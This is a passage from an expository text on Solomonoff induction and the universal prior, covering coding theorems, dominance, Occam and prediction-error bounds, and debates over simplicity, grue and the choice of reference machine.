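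How near depends on t, the length of a program that does all the bookkeeping for T. If t were 500, the longer programs could multiply the probability of x by as much as 2⁵⁰² without contradicting the theorem, though nothing in the proof suggests that they do. We therefore can't use the theorem to determine which of two strings is more probable if their complexities differ by ten bits, but we can if they differ by a thousand.

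### A prior for sequences that continue

The discrete prior requires the machine to stop after printing x, which makes it awkward for prediction. If x is a string of n zeros, for example, the program has to specify n, and m(x) has to shrink towards zero as n grows, since the values for all n add up to at most 1. But a learner who has seen a million zeros is mainly interested in programs that print zeros for ever.

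The sequential universal prior M(x) is the probability that a random program's output begins with x. A short program can print zeros forever, so if x is all zeros, M(x) is at least that program's probability, however long x is.

The universal prior M uses a machine that, like Solomonoff's, has one-way input and output tapes. M(x) is the sum of 2^(−|p|) over the inputs p that are just long enough to make the output begin with x. Levin called such machines monotone because extra input can only extend the output.

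Gács gives the probability that y follows x as M(xy)/M(x), where xy is x followed by y. Of the total probability of programs whose output begins with x, this is the share belonging to programs that continue with y. A learner who guesses and checks on a monotone machine would predict y with the same probability.

These probabilities can add up to less than one. Suppose that M(x) = 0.10, M(x0) = 0.06 and M(x1) = 0.03. After x, the prior gives 0 a chance of 60% and 1 a chance of 30%. The other 10% is the chance that the machine prints nothing after x, either because it stops or because it runs forever without printing. The discrete prior also loses probability. The values of m(x) for all strings add up to the chance that a randomly drawn program stops, which Bédard calls the halting probability. This is below 1 because some programs never stop. On the pattern-repeating machine, every program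 stops, so no probability is lost.

A semimeasure is an assignment of probabilities that may lose some in this way. In the sequential case, the values for x0 and x1 can add up to less than the value for x, but not more.

### Where the shortest program no longer matches

The coding theorem fails for M. Let Km(x) be the length of the shortest input that makes the output begin with x. That input alone contributes 2^(−Km(x)) to M(x), so −log₂ M(x) is never larger than Km(x). But Gács (1983) proved in *On the relation between descriptional complexity and algorithmic probability* that Km(x) can exceed −log₂ M(x) by more than any fixed constant.

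In the codeword construction for the discrete prior, any free stretch of the line can be assigned to any string. The sequential prior is harder to handle because the inputs for x0 must come from those already set aside for x, since output that begins with x0 also begins with x. By the time more inputs are needed for x0, some of that space may have been assigned to x1, and what is left may be in many small pieces. The string x0 can then have a large total probability even though no single short input produces it.

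The gap grows very slowly. According to *Increasing the Gap between Descriptional Complexity and Algorithmic Probability*, Gács showed that for infinitely many strings it is larger than a version of the inverse Ackermann function. This function grows without limit but stays below 10 for any string a computer could store. Day then raised this lower bound.

The gap is also at most 2 log₂ Km(x) plus a constant, a 1970 result of Alexander Zvonkin and Levin cited in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*. If the shortest input has a million bits, the gap is at most about 40 bits plus that constant. Levin later showed that for data drawn from any computable probability distribution, with probability 1, the gap stays below some constant for the whole sequence, though the constant may differ between sequences. Using only the shortest program therefore usually gives the data nearly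 the same probability as adding up all the programs, but no single constant bounds the gap for every string.

### The same prior as a mixture of predictors

There is a second way to describe M, which makes no direct mention of program length. A universal machine starts by reading an interpreter for some other machine and then behaves like that machine. Number the machines 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let rᵢ be the interpreter for machine i. Let νᵢ(x) be the chance that machine i, reading fair coin flips, produces output that begins with x. The universal machine first has to draw some interpreter, and the flips after that serve as input to the machine it imitates. Therefore

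M(x) = the sum over all i of 2^(−|rᵢ|) · νᵢ(x).

Each νᵢ is a predictor, since it assigns a probability to every possible beginning of a sequence. A machine that ignores its input and prints 010101… gives every beginning of that sequence a probability of 1. A machine that copies its input gives every string of n bits a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, as a fair coin does. A machine that reads two flips at a time and prints 0 when both are 0 and 1 otherwise gives the same probabilities as a coin that lands on 1 three times in four. The randomness comes from the coin flips a machine reads as input, so deterministic programs can represent random processes.

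The universal prior can also predict sequences that are partly random. Gács considers a sequence with the digits of π in the even positions and random digits in the odd positions. As the sequence gets longer, the probability the prior assigns to the correct digit of π tends to 1, while the probability it assigns to each of the ten possible random digits tends to 1/10.

The mixture contains every semicomputable semimeasure. A semimeasure is semicomputable if some procedure can produce rising estimates that approach its true values, without necessarily giving a bound on the remaining error. *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability* (Sterkenburg, 2017) attributes to Levin the key result that, for every such semimeasure, some monotone machine produces it from fair coin flips. The machine calculates rising estimates of the probability of each string x, and whenever an estimate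 goes up, it sets aside more of the possible inputs for x. *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (Levin, 2010), a translation of Levin's 1971 dissertation under Kolmogorov, covers both the universal semimeasure and machines of this kind.

Every term in the mixture is zero or positive, so the total is at least as large as any single term:

M(x) ≥ 2^(−|rᵢ|) · νᵢ(x).

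Mathematicians say that M dominates νᵢ because M gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that νᵢ gives it. If the interpreter for νᵢ has 30 bits, that fraction is about a billionth, whether the string has ten bits or ten billion. Bounds on the prior's prediction errors rely on the fraction staying the same as the string gets longer.

The discrete prior m has the same property. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* shows that, for any semicomputable distribution f, m(x) is at least 2^(−K(f)) f(x), up to a constant factor, where K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f. So the penalty for not knowing the true distribution in advance is roughly the number of bits needed to describe it.

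Levin used dominance to argue that M is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about the source of the data. If M gives a set of sequences zero probability, every predictor in the mixture does too, so assuming that the data come from M excludes only what all of those predictors exclude. *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026) gives this as a justification for using M as an a priori probability, and Sterkenburg describes assuming M as the weakest possible assumption about how the data were generated. However, the assumption is weak only relative to the mixture, because a process that no semicomputable predictor describes has no guaranteed share of the prior.

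Dominance also gives a general test of statistical hypotheses. In a letter to Kolmogorov translated in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009), Levin proposed comparing the probability P(x) that a hypothesis gives the data with the a priori probability M(x). If P(x) is less than M(x)/2ᵏ, the data count against the hypothesis. A true hypothesis seldom fails this test. Among strings of any one length, those that fail have a total P-probability below 2⁻ᵏ, because their total M-probability is at most 1. One can therefore apply the test without deciding beforehand what kind of irregularity to look for.

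### Why the missing probability can't be restored

*Quantum Algorithmic Entropy* notes that no computable measure dominates all the others. A mixture that dominates every computable predictor therefore can't be computable itself, even if it mixes only predictors that lose no probability and can be calculated to any accuracy.

To see why, take any computable predictor and write a program that calculates its prediction at each step, then prints the bit to which it assigned the lower probability. The predictor gives the first n bits of this sequence a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ or less. A second computable predictor, which always assigns probability 1 to the next bit of this sequence, gives them a probability of 1. No constant factor can bound the ratio between these probabilities for every n, so the original predictor doesn't dominate the second.

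This also explains why the universal prior has to lose some probability. Suppose that M lost none, so that its values for all strings of any given length added up to exactly 1. We could then run the universal machine on all inputs at once and stop when the estimates for strings of that length added up to at least 0.999. Since the estimates can only rise, and by at most 0.001 in total, each would be within 0.001 of its final value. The same method would work for any other accuracy, so M would be a computable measure that dominates all the others, and no such measure exists.

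One can still divide the probabilities for the next symbol by their total, so that 60% and 30% become 67% and 33%. But the result is no longer semicomputable, because the estimate of the total may also keep rising.

### Other weights and other coins

In the mixture, a predictor with a short interpreter gets a high weight. Sterkenburg showed that these weights are not unique, so they don't by themselves show a direct preference for simple predictors. The list of predictors includes mixtures of all the predictors on the list, so one can move some weight from one of these mixtures to the other predictors without changing M.

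The computer scientist Marcus Hutter argued that giving the i-th predictor a weight of 2^(−K(i)) is optimal because these weights are at least as large as any other semicomputable weights, up to a constant factor. Sterkenburg proved that every universal mixture can be rewritten with weights that have this property, and concluded that the supposed optimality is meaningless.

His main result concerns the coin. Suppose the learner's coin lands on 1 nine times in ten. The program 111 then has probability 0.729 and the program 000 has probability 0.001, although both have three bits. Even a program of twenty 1s, with probability about 0.12, is more likely than 000. A program of l bits therefore no longer has probability 2⁻ˡ.

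Sterkenburg nevertheless proved that this biased coin leads to the same set of universal priors as a fair one. For any universal machine that reads the biased coin, another produces exactly the same prior from a fair coin, and vice versa. The theorem holds for any computable source of random bits, provided that no single infinite sequence of bits has a positive probability and every interpreter has some chance of coming up.

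Solomonoff defended his prior partly by arguing that the learner has no reason to prefer one input to another of the same length, and partly by appealing to Occam's razor. Sterkenburg argues that the theorem undermines both defences as far as they depend on the fair coin, because the fair coin is only one of many ways to define the same priors.

Randomly sampled programs favour simple outputs even when a biased coin is used to draw them. Every discrete prior in the set obeys the coding theorem, so it gives x a probability of 2^(−K(x)) up to a constant factor, and the coin's bias can affect only that constant.

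## What keeping only the programs that fit achieves

The universal prior gives the probabilities of programs before the learner sees any data. The learner then discards the programs that contradict the data. The pattern-repeating machine is small enough that we can work out the effect exactly by counting programs. Its three-bit programs repeat a two-bit pattern, its six-bit programs repeat a four-bit pattern, and its ten-bit programs write out all eight bits of the output.

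### The pattern-repeating machine after four bits

Suppose the learner draws one of the 1,024 ten-bit strings at random and keeps it only if the machine's output begins with 0101. There are 160 such strings:

- 128 begin with 001 and make the machine repeat 01.
- 16 begin with 100101 and make it repeat 0101.
- 16 begin with 110101 and write the output in full, one for each choice of the last four bits.

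All the strings in the first two groups and one in the third continue with another 0101. That makes 145 of the 160, or about 91%. A learner who drew eight-bit outputs directly would give this continuation a 1 in 16 chance.

| Output seen so far | Strings that survive | Share of survivors that print 01010101 | Chance of predicting the next bit correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1,024 | 14% | 50% |
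| 0 | 512 | 28% | 50% |
| 01 | 256 | 57% | 75% |
| 010 | 192 | 76% | 83% |
| 0101 | 160 | 91% | 95% |
| 01010 | 152 | 95% | 97% |
| 010101 | 148 | 98% | 99% |
| 0101010 | 146 | 99% | 99% |

As on the four-program machine, filtering does not change the odds between the programs that remain, so 001 is eight times as likely as 100101 in every row of the table. The learner grows more confident because filtering removes rival programs, most of which are long. Of the 256 programs that write the output in full, 16 match the first four bits and one matches all eight.

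With other data, the filter removes the simple programs. If the output begins with 0110, no two-bit pattern fits, and the 32 surviving strings are split evenly between the six-bit program that repeats 0110 and the ten-bit programs. If the fifth bit is 1, the six-bit program is removed too. Only programs that write the output in full remain, so the learner can only guess the remaining bits. The average length of an accepted program is 5.5 bits before any data, 4 bits after 0101, 8 bits after 0110 and 10 bits after 01101.

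If a hypothesis starts with a probability of zero, filtering can't raise it. Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate this with Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every proportion of black ravens from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. After 1,000 ravens, all black, the rule gives a 99% chance that the next ten will be black and a 50% chance that the next thousand will be. But the probability that every raven in an endless series is black stays at zero, however many black ravens are observed.

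The universal prior avoids this problem because some short program prints 1s for ever. As n grows, the total probability of programs whose output begins with n 1s shrinks towards the probability of those that print only 1s for ever. Among the programs that fit, the share that print only 1s therefore approaches 100%.

### How wrong a program that fits can be

Suppose the learner classifies things such as pictures, and the examples are independent draws from a fixed source. A program's error is the chance that it misclassifies the next draw. A program with an error of 5% has only a 0.6% chance of fitting 100 examples, but if the learner considers millions of such programs, some will probably fit by luck. The Occam bound accounts for this by allowing a larger error for less probable programs.

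Let P(h) be the prior probability of hypothesis h, n the number of examples, and δ the acceptable risk that the learner is misled.

1. Give each hypothesis its own error limit, ε(h) = (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/n.
2. A hypothesis whose error is above its limit fits all n examples with probability at most (1 − ε(h))ⁿ. This is at most e^(−ε(h)n), which equals δP(h).
3. Add these probabilities for all the hypotheses above their limits. The prior probabilities add up to at most 1, so the chance that any of these hypotheses fits is at most δ.

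With probability at least 1 − δ, then, every hypothesis that fits has an error of at most

(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/n.

Because this holds for all of them at once, the learner can choose among the survivors in any way at all.

A 100-bit program has a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and ln(2¹⁰⁰) is about 69.3. If δ is 0.05, the second term adds 3.0. To guarantee an error of at most 5%, the learner needs 72.3/0.05 examples, or about 1,450. Each additional bit of program length requires about 14 more examples. Increasing the confidence by reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001 requires only about 80 more.

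The bound also gives no useful guarantee for a program that memorises the data. If the labels are as irregular as coin flips, a program that stores all n of them needs about n bits. Its error limit is then at least ln 2, or 69%, which is higher than the 50% error expected from guessing. The limit can fall below 50% only if the program is shorter than about 0.72 bits per example.

The bound holds even if the prior is badly chosen, although it may then be too high to be useful. McAllester, who works on guarantees of this type, assumes no relation between the prior and the source of the examples. But the derivation does require future examples to come from the same source as the old ones. If all the training pictures were taken in daylight, the bound does not apply to pictures taken at night.

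### When the learner accepts a random survivor

The Occam bound depends on the prior probability of the program the learner ends up with, and a random survivor may be a long one. On the pattern-repeating machine, one accepted draw in ten after 0101 is a program that writes out its output in full. Buzaglo and colleagues proved a bound that depends instead on the target, the rule that actually generates the labels. If a random draw is equivalent to the target with probability p, then with probability at least 1 − δ the accepted hypothesis has an error of at most ε once the number of examples exceeds

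(ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ))/ε.

For a target with a 100-bit program and ε and δ both 0.05, this comes to about 1,610 examples. A learner who draws at random needs only about 160 more examples than the Occam bound requires for the 100-bit program itself.

The proof uses the fact that the learner could write down a long list of random programs before seeing the data, then go down the list and stop at the first program that fits. The target, or a program equivalent to it, probably appears within the first few multiples of 1/p entries. Since that program fits any data, the learner never gets past it. The accepted program is therefore one of a limited number of candidates chosen without reference to the data. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is roughly ln(1/p). The stopping point depends on the data, but this does little harm because even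 a very crude limit on the length of the list adds only a few units to the logarithm.

So the amount of data needed depends on the target's complexity, not on the size of the programs the learner draws. Suppose every draw is a string of a million bits. A bound that treated all 2^1,000,000 strings as separate candidates would require nearly 14 million examples. But if the machine ignores everything after a program's end marker, a target with a 100-bit program still has a prior probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and about 1,610 examples are enough.

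Buzaglo and colleagues point out that this advantage disappears if the learner draws uniformly from valid descriptions that end exactly at their marker, because those descriptions have no free bits. Applying Occam's razor to the strings themselves would also fail in the million-bit example, because all the strings are equally probable, which leaves no basis for preferring one.

With the same target and a slightly larger sample of about 1,830 examples, there is a 95% chance that hypotheses with an error of 5% or more together have less than 5% of the posterior probability.

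### Solomonoff's bound on total prediction error

Successive symbols in a sequence are rarely independent, so the Occam bound doesn't apply to them directly. Solomonoff's bound does, and the table above shows how it works. Suppose the output is 01010101, and the learner predicts each bit by sampling a new program that fits the bits so far. The chances of a wrong prediction are 1/2, 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on, which add up to about 1.5 expected mistakes in eight predictions.

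Multiplying the chances of a correct prediction at each step gives 145/1024, the prior probability of the whole output. For any probability q, the chance of a mistake, 1 − q, is at most ln(1/q). The chances of a mistake at each step therefore add up to at most ln(1024/145), or about 1.95. Since the output has a three-bit program, its prior probability is at least 2⁻³, which gives a slightly weaker limit of 3 ln 2, or about 2.08.

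For the irregular output 01101000, whose shortest program has ten bits, the limit is 10 ln 2, or about 6.9. The learner makes 4.5 mistakes on average, more than the 4 expected from tossing a coin, because it favours patterns and this output has none.

On a universal machine, the same reasoning applies to sequences that never end. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) gives the limit on the average number of mistakes as K ln 2, where K is the complexity of the source, the length of its shortest program. If a 100-bit program generates the sequence, the learner makes at most about 69 mistakes on average, however long the sequence continues. When the symbols are bits, no method can do much better in general, because each step reveals at most one bit about the source.

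When the source is itself random, a predictor should aim for the source's own probability for the next symbol. Solomonoff's *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* restates his 1978 theorem on how closely the universal prior matches that probability. The error at each step is the squared difference between the probabilities that the universal prior and the source give to a 1. The expected total of these errors over the whole sequence is at most about ½ K ln 2. (Chernov and colleagues have K ln 2 because they add the squares for both symbols.) The theorem follows from dominance, with 2⁻ᴷ as the guaranteed fraction.

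For a source with a complexity of 100 bits, the total is about 35. The learner's probabilities can therefore be wrong by 0.1 or more only about 3,500 times on average, even in an infinite sequence. The learner may still often predict the wrong symbol, since even someone who knows that the source is a fair coin guesses wrong half the time. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* therefore compares the learner's mistakes with those of a predictor that knows the true probabilities.

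The theorem assumes that the source is computable, meaning that some program can calculate its probabilities. Rathmanner and Hutter consider this a very weak assumption, since every physical system they know of meets it. A coin whose bias is an uncomputable number fails this assumption, so it has no finite K to put into the formula.

The theorem also limits only the total error, so the mistakes can come at any time. Solomonoff gives the example of a system that has answered many algebra questions and then suddenly has to answer linguistics questions. Its errors will not stay small, because a source that can answer both kinds of question takes a longer program, and the larger K allows more total error.

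Even in a very regular sequence, the errors don't shrink steadily. After n 1s in a row, the universal prior gives a 0 a probability of about 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. A number with a short description, such as a million, has a lower K(n) than a typical number of its size. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that a 0 is therefore slightly more probable after 1,000,000 1s than after 982,093, though both probabilities are tiny.

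For some sources the limit is far too high. Chernov and colleagues imagine a sequence in which every symbol is the same complicated picture, 512 pixels square in full colour. The picture may take about 6.3 million bits to describe, so the theorem allows a total error of over 4 million, yet any sensible learner would predict the same picture after seeing it a few times. Chernov and colleagues proved a sharper bound that replaces K with the complexity of the source given what the learner has already seen. Once the first picture is known, little remains to describe, and the limit on later errors drops to a small constant.

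### Shalizi's objection

Both bounds hold for any prior, not just one that favours simplicity. The total error in predicting a sequence is at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true source. This equals K ln 2 only when w is 2⁻ᴷ. The Occam bound holds for any P(h) that the learner fixes in advance.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, accepts such theorems but argues that people who use them to prove Occam's razor have misread them. In his view, the proofs work because there are few short programs, so a learner who looks only at short ones searches a small set. Any other small set would work as well, including a set of elaborate rules.

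His example numbers all possible rules in a fixed order, such as shortest first. With n examples, the learner considers only the rules numbered m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than n. For m = 5, the program is more than 7,000 bits long, and for m = 7 it has about 2.3 million bits. But if n is 130, the set contains only 31 rules. A rule with an error of 5% or more fits 130 examples with probability at most 0.95¹³⁰, or 0.0013, so the chance that any such rule among the 31 fits is at most about 4%. A rule from this set that fits 130 examples has the same guarantee as a 100-bit program that fits 1,450.

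These rules are long but not complex. A short program can calculate m^(m^m), find the rule with that number and run it, so each rule has low Kolmogorov complexity. But the objection also applies to complex rules. The learner could choose 31 programs of a million bits each by tossing a coin before seeing any data. Almost certainly none would have a short description, and the calculation would be exactly the same.

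The guarantee for short programs still holds despite the objection. Every language has only a few short programs, so anyone who chooses a language in advance can trust a short program that fits enough data. But this follows from fixing the language, and the bounds don't show that rules short in one language are true more often than those short in another.

The objection also leaves open whether any rule in the small set will fit the data. If the labels are unrelated to the 31 coin-tossed programs, the chance that one of them matches 130 evenly balanced labels is about 2 in 10³⁸. The learner would almost certainly have no rule to apply the guarantee to, however strong the guarantee was. In the bound for random survivors, this problem appears as a tiny value of p. A set of short programs is more useful than a set of arbitrary ones only if short programs fit the data that people actually meet,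 and whether they do depends on the world rather than on the counting argument.

Shalizi also separates truth from accurate prediction. Someone with little data may predict better with a model they know to be false, because the true one has too many quantities to estimate. He thinks a defence of the razor has to explain why choosing the simplest theory is a better way to reach the truth than choosing the one whose statement has the fewest letter e's. The bounds limit how often a rule will be wrong, and a false rule can stay within that limit.

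### Data that contain errors

The filter described so far rejects a program for a single mismatch. If 1% of labels are wrong, the true rule has about one chance in two million of matching every label in a random sample of 1,450, so the learner will almost certainly reject it. Any program that survives must reproduce the wrong labels as well as the correct ones.

One remedy is to relax the check, if the learner knows the rate at which the best available rule disagrees with the labels. Buzaglo and colleagues let the learner accept any draw whose error on the examples is at most ε above this rate, and show that the draw's error on new examples will probably be at most 2ε above it. However, the data needed then grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. For a 100-bit target and a total excess of 5%, their inequality requires about 60,000 examples, compared with 1,610 for clean data.

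The increase comes from noisy labels making it easier to mislead the learner. One mistake is enough to eliminate a bad rule when labels are clean, but when they are noisy the learner has to tell a rule that is wrong 6% of the time from one that is wrong 1% of the time.

For sequences, the universal prior needs no separate treatment of noise. Take 1,000 bits that alternate between 0 and 1, except for ten errors in random places. A program can generate the alternating pattern and then flip ten listed bits. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose the ten places, so the list takes about 78 bits, plus about ten more to give its length, which is far shorter than storing all 1,000 bits.

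Another program treats the errors as random. It outputs alternating bits but flips each one with probability 1/100, using coin flips from its input. It gives these particular 1,000 bits a probability of 0.01¹⁰ × 0.99⁹⁹⁰, or about 2⁻⁸¹, so getting the right coin flips to reproduce the data exactly takes about 81 bits. This is close to the 88 bits for the list, and the prior includes both programs.

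Solomonoff states the general rule, which weights each hypothesis by its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gave to the data. Discarding programs that don't fit is the special case in which every program gives the data a probability of either 0 or 1.

This rule relies on the hypotheses describing the noise correctly. McAllester cites experiments from 1995 in which Bayesian methods tended to overfit when their assumptions failed, meaning that they fit accidents of the data as if they were real patterns. In some constructed cases, every available hypothesis is wrong about the noise, and the posterior keeps predicting worse than the best single rule no matter how much data arrives.

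### Narrow predictions and short programs

When hypotheses assign probabilities to data, the data can change the odds between two hypotheses that both fit. Suppose someone picks a four-sided or a twenty-sided die with equal probability, rolls it three times and reports 3, 1 and 4. Both dice can produce these numbers, but the four-sided die does so with probability (1/4)³ and the twenty-sided die with probability (1/20)³, so the four-sided die is now 125 times as likely. This is the size principle: among hypotheses that could have produced the data, the data favour those that spread their predictions over fewer possibilities.

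The preference doesn't depend on program length. It would hold even if the programs for the two dice had the same number of bits. Adding instructions that do nothing makes a program longer but doesn't widen its predictions, so the size principle doesn't penalise the extra length.

The two preferences also respond differently to data. Program length affects the odds once, through the prior, while the size principle affects them again with every observation. Suppose one hypothesis is that someone is picking whole numbers at random from 1 to 1,000, and another is that they are picking from a list of five particular numbers in that range. The list adds about 50 bits to the program, so the second hypothesis starts with odds of about 2⁵⁰ to 1 against it. But each number that comes from the list is 200 times as likely under the second hypothesis, so after seven such numbers the longer program is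 more probable.

Both effects are present in the pattern-repeating machine. The odds between surviving programs never change, because each program prints a single output. But programs that repeat a two-bit pattern make up half of all draws before the data and 80% of those that remain after 0101 appears. The first four bits of their output can take only four values, one of which is 0101. For programs that repeat a four-bit pattern, and for those that write out eight bits, the first four bits can take sixteen values. Each of these groups therefore loses fifteen-sixteenths of its weight when 0101 appears, while the two-bit group loses only three-quarters. Someone who treats each group as a single hypothesis will see the filter favour the simplest one.

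The size principle applies only if the hypothesis is supposed to explain which examples turn up. If a teacher picks numbers for her own reasons and only tells the learner whether each one is on the list, every hypothesis that gives the right answers gives them with probability 1, so a narrower hypothesis has no advantage. The Occam bound covers this second case, because its hypotheses label the pictures but don't predict which ones will arrive. Any preference among the rules that fit therefore has to come from the prior.

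## Whether the argument justifies preferring simple hypotheses

As a defence of Occam's razor, the counting argument runs roughly like this:

1. Before seeing any data, a learner has no reason to prefer one input string to another of the same length, so they should all have the same probability.
2. If they do, short programs are more probable than long ones.
3. So when a simple and a complicated hypothesis both fit the data, the simple one is more likely to be true.

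Step 2 is arithmetic and holds on any given machine, but the length of a hypothesis depends on the machine. The philosopher Schwarz notes in *Simplicity and indifference* that we can devise a language that expresses any given theory, or any given data, in a single letter.

### A one-bit program for any string

On the pattern-repeating machine, 01010101 is 145 times as likely as the irregular string 01101000. We can add an instruction that makes the machine read one bit first. If that bit is 0, the machine prints 01101000 and stops. If it is 1, the machine runs the remaining bits as the original machine would.

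Every old program still works with a 1 added to the front, but its probability halves. The probability of 01010101 therefore drops to 145/2048. The irregular string gets 1/2 from its new one-bit program and 1/2048 from its old one, for a total of 1025/2048. It is now about seven times as likely as 01010101.

The same change works on a universal machine, with any string s in place of 01101000. The altered machine is still universal, because each of the old interpreters still works when a 1 is put in front of it. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes the equivalent trick for programming languages, where the designer reserves one very short program to stand for a long program in the old language.

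The usual reply is that program lengths in different languages differ by at most a constant, the length of an interpreter. In this example, the constant depends heavily on the direction of translation. Running old programs on the new machine takes one extra bit, but running new programs on the old machine requires an interpreter that contains s or can compute it. If s is a record of a million coin flips, that interpreter needs about a million bits.

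Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that the reply depends on whether the machines or the data are fixed first. Suppose two people choose their machines, with interpreters of 200,000 bits, and then collect data. After a billion bits, their values for the complexity of the data differ by at most 0.0002 bits per bit of data, and this bound keeps shrinking as they collect more. But if the data come first, the difference between two machines can be arbitrarily large, because for any finite body of data there are universal machines whose interpreters are longer than the data.

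The constant also matters for prediction. Solomonoff's bound limits the average number of mistakes on a deterministic sequence to K ln 2, so a language that adds 200,000 bits to K raises the limit by about 139,000 mistakes. At one prediction a day, making that many mistakes would take about 380 years, even if every prediction were wrong. The learner may make fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

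Guess and check requires the learner to fix the machine before seeing the data, so the learner can't tailor the machine to that data. But it doesn't help the learner decide which machine to fix, and someone who happens to start with a strange one has still followed the procedure correctly.

### Grue emeralds

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the standard example of a strange language. In it, an emerald is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is green and, if the date is still in the future, also grue. The hypotheses "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the data equally well, but they disagree about any emerald first examined after the date.

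Observations of emeralds can be coded as 1 for green and 0 for blue. The program for the green hypothesis prints 1s for ever. The program for the grue hypothesis prints t 1s and then 0s for ever, where t is the number of emeralds examined before the date in the definition of grue. It therefore has to store t or a way to calculate it. If t is a typical number of about a million, this takes at least 20 bits, and the universal prior on an ordinary machine favours green by odds of roughly a million to one.

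This result depends on how the observations are encoded. Someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where bleen emeralds are blue if examined before the date t and green otherwise, would write 1 for grue and 0 for bleen. On the same machine, "all emeralds are grue" is now the program that prints 1s for ever, and "all emeralds are green" is the one that has to store t, so the odds of a million to one favour grue.

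Neither speaker can appeal to the data before date t, because until then the two hypotheses make the same predictions and their relative odds don't change. The invariance theorem doesn't help either, because translating between the two languages requires specifying t, which makes the theorem's constant about as large as the simplicity advantage in dispute. If emeralds stay green, the grue speaker will find out soon after t, but only once the prediction that mattered has failed.

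Schwarz replies that everyone has this problem, not just followers of Solomonoff. If it is irrational to conclude that all emeralds are grue, whatever language one speaks, then something objective must favour hypotheses stated in terms of green. He thinks there must be a privileged language for measuring simplicity, and tentatively suggests that its basic terms express what the philosopher David Lewis called perfectly natural properties.

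If a privileged language is what makes green a better hypothesis than grue, the preference for green comes from the choice of language, before any programs are counted. The counting argument can then usefully turn a preference for some basic terms into a prior over all computable hypotheses, but it can't supply that preference. Rival theories of induction have no better answer to grue.

### Attempts to settle the language

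The large constants might come only from artificial languages that nobody would choose. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* expresses the hope that there is a set of natural programming languages with only small constants between them. People who use these languages would then agree about which hypotheses are simple, but that would not explain why the world should suit the languages people find natural.

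Rathmanner and Hutter call the choice of machine one of the field's outstanding problems. They show that choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing a code for the machines it imitates, and they expect a natural code to be easier to argue for than a natural machine.

Others have looked for a mathematical test of naturalness. In 2010, Müller tried to base one on the probability that one universal machine simulates another, an attempt that *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls remarkable but unsuccessful. One could instead require the chosen machine and some reference machine each to have a short interpreter on the other, but the same work observes that this only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine. It also warns that a bad choice of machine matters more for an agent that acts on its predictions, because no invariance theorem limits the resulting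 harm.

A learner can't avoid the arbitrary choice of machine by averaging over all machines. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have equal weight, and choosing the weights is as arbitrary as choosing a machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that this averaging gives the same class of priors as single machines do.

*Realism about the external world* (2026) accepts only predictions that are the same on every universal machine. One such prediction is that the probability of another 1 approaches 100% as a run of 1s gets longer. But for a run of any particular length, someone can add an instruction, as above, that makes a 0 more likely to come next. So under this restriction the theory makes no prediction about the next emerald, only about what happens in the limit.

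Solomonoff came to welcome the subjectivity of choosing a reference machine. According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015), he found an objective universal machine and rejected it because it contained no prior information. On this view, the machine represents what the learner already knows, so people who know different things should use different machines. The paper instead proposes an objective standard, which uses the universe as the reference machine and measures the complexity of a message by the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it.

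*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) develops the subjective view in detail. It replaces simplicity with accessibility, which depends on the information a learner can already consult. For someone who knows the play, "Text of Hamlet" is enough to specify *Hamlet*, while someone without a copy would need the whole text. Formally, the paper gives the universal machine a second tape that holds this background information. A program is then short if it can fetch most of what it needs from that tape.

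They compare this learner with any other predictor by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what happened. The learner's loss can exceed the other predictor's by at most the amount of information about the data that is in the other predictor's code but not on the background tape, plus a constant. For example, a predictor with next year's football results stored in its code will have a lower loss, but nobody could deliberately write such a predictor before the results are known.

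This is a good reason to use everything one knows, and it makes the choice of machine less worrying for anyone whose background tape already contains the common programming languages. However, it guarantees only that the learner will do nearly as well as any accessible method, and gives no reason to think that accessible hypotheses are true. It also leaves the grue problem unsolved, because if all of someone's books and instruments described the world in terms of grue, the grue hypothesis would be the accessible one.

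### Indifferent between what?

Premise 1 applies the principle of indifference, by which people should give equal probability to possibilities when they have no evidence favouring any of them. Schwarz defends the principle with the example of a murder that the gardener, the butler or the cook could have committed. Someone who felt sure without evidence that the gardener did it would be making a mistake, and Schwarz can't see what other rule they would be breaking.

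But the principle of indifference gives different answers depending on how one divides the possibilities. In an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. If every length is equally likely, the next cube has a 1/2 chance of having sides shorter than 1 cm. If every volume from 0 to 8 cubic centimetres is equally likely, the chance is 1/8.

A learner can likewise be indifferent between programs or between the behaviours they produce. Schwarz imagines 1,000 ravens, each black or white, and someone who sees 100 of them, all black. If every way of colouring the 1,000 ravens started out equally probable, the chance that the rest are all black would be 2⁻⁹⁰⁰. The next raven would be as likely to be white as black, even after 999 black ones.

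Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same reasoning to evolution. Each creature in an infinite population has a fixed rule that answers any number from 0 to 18 with a number in that range. The creatures meet one number each day, and only those that answer correctly survive. If every possible rule is equally common at the start, the survivors do no better than chance when they meet a new number.

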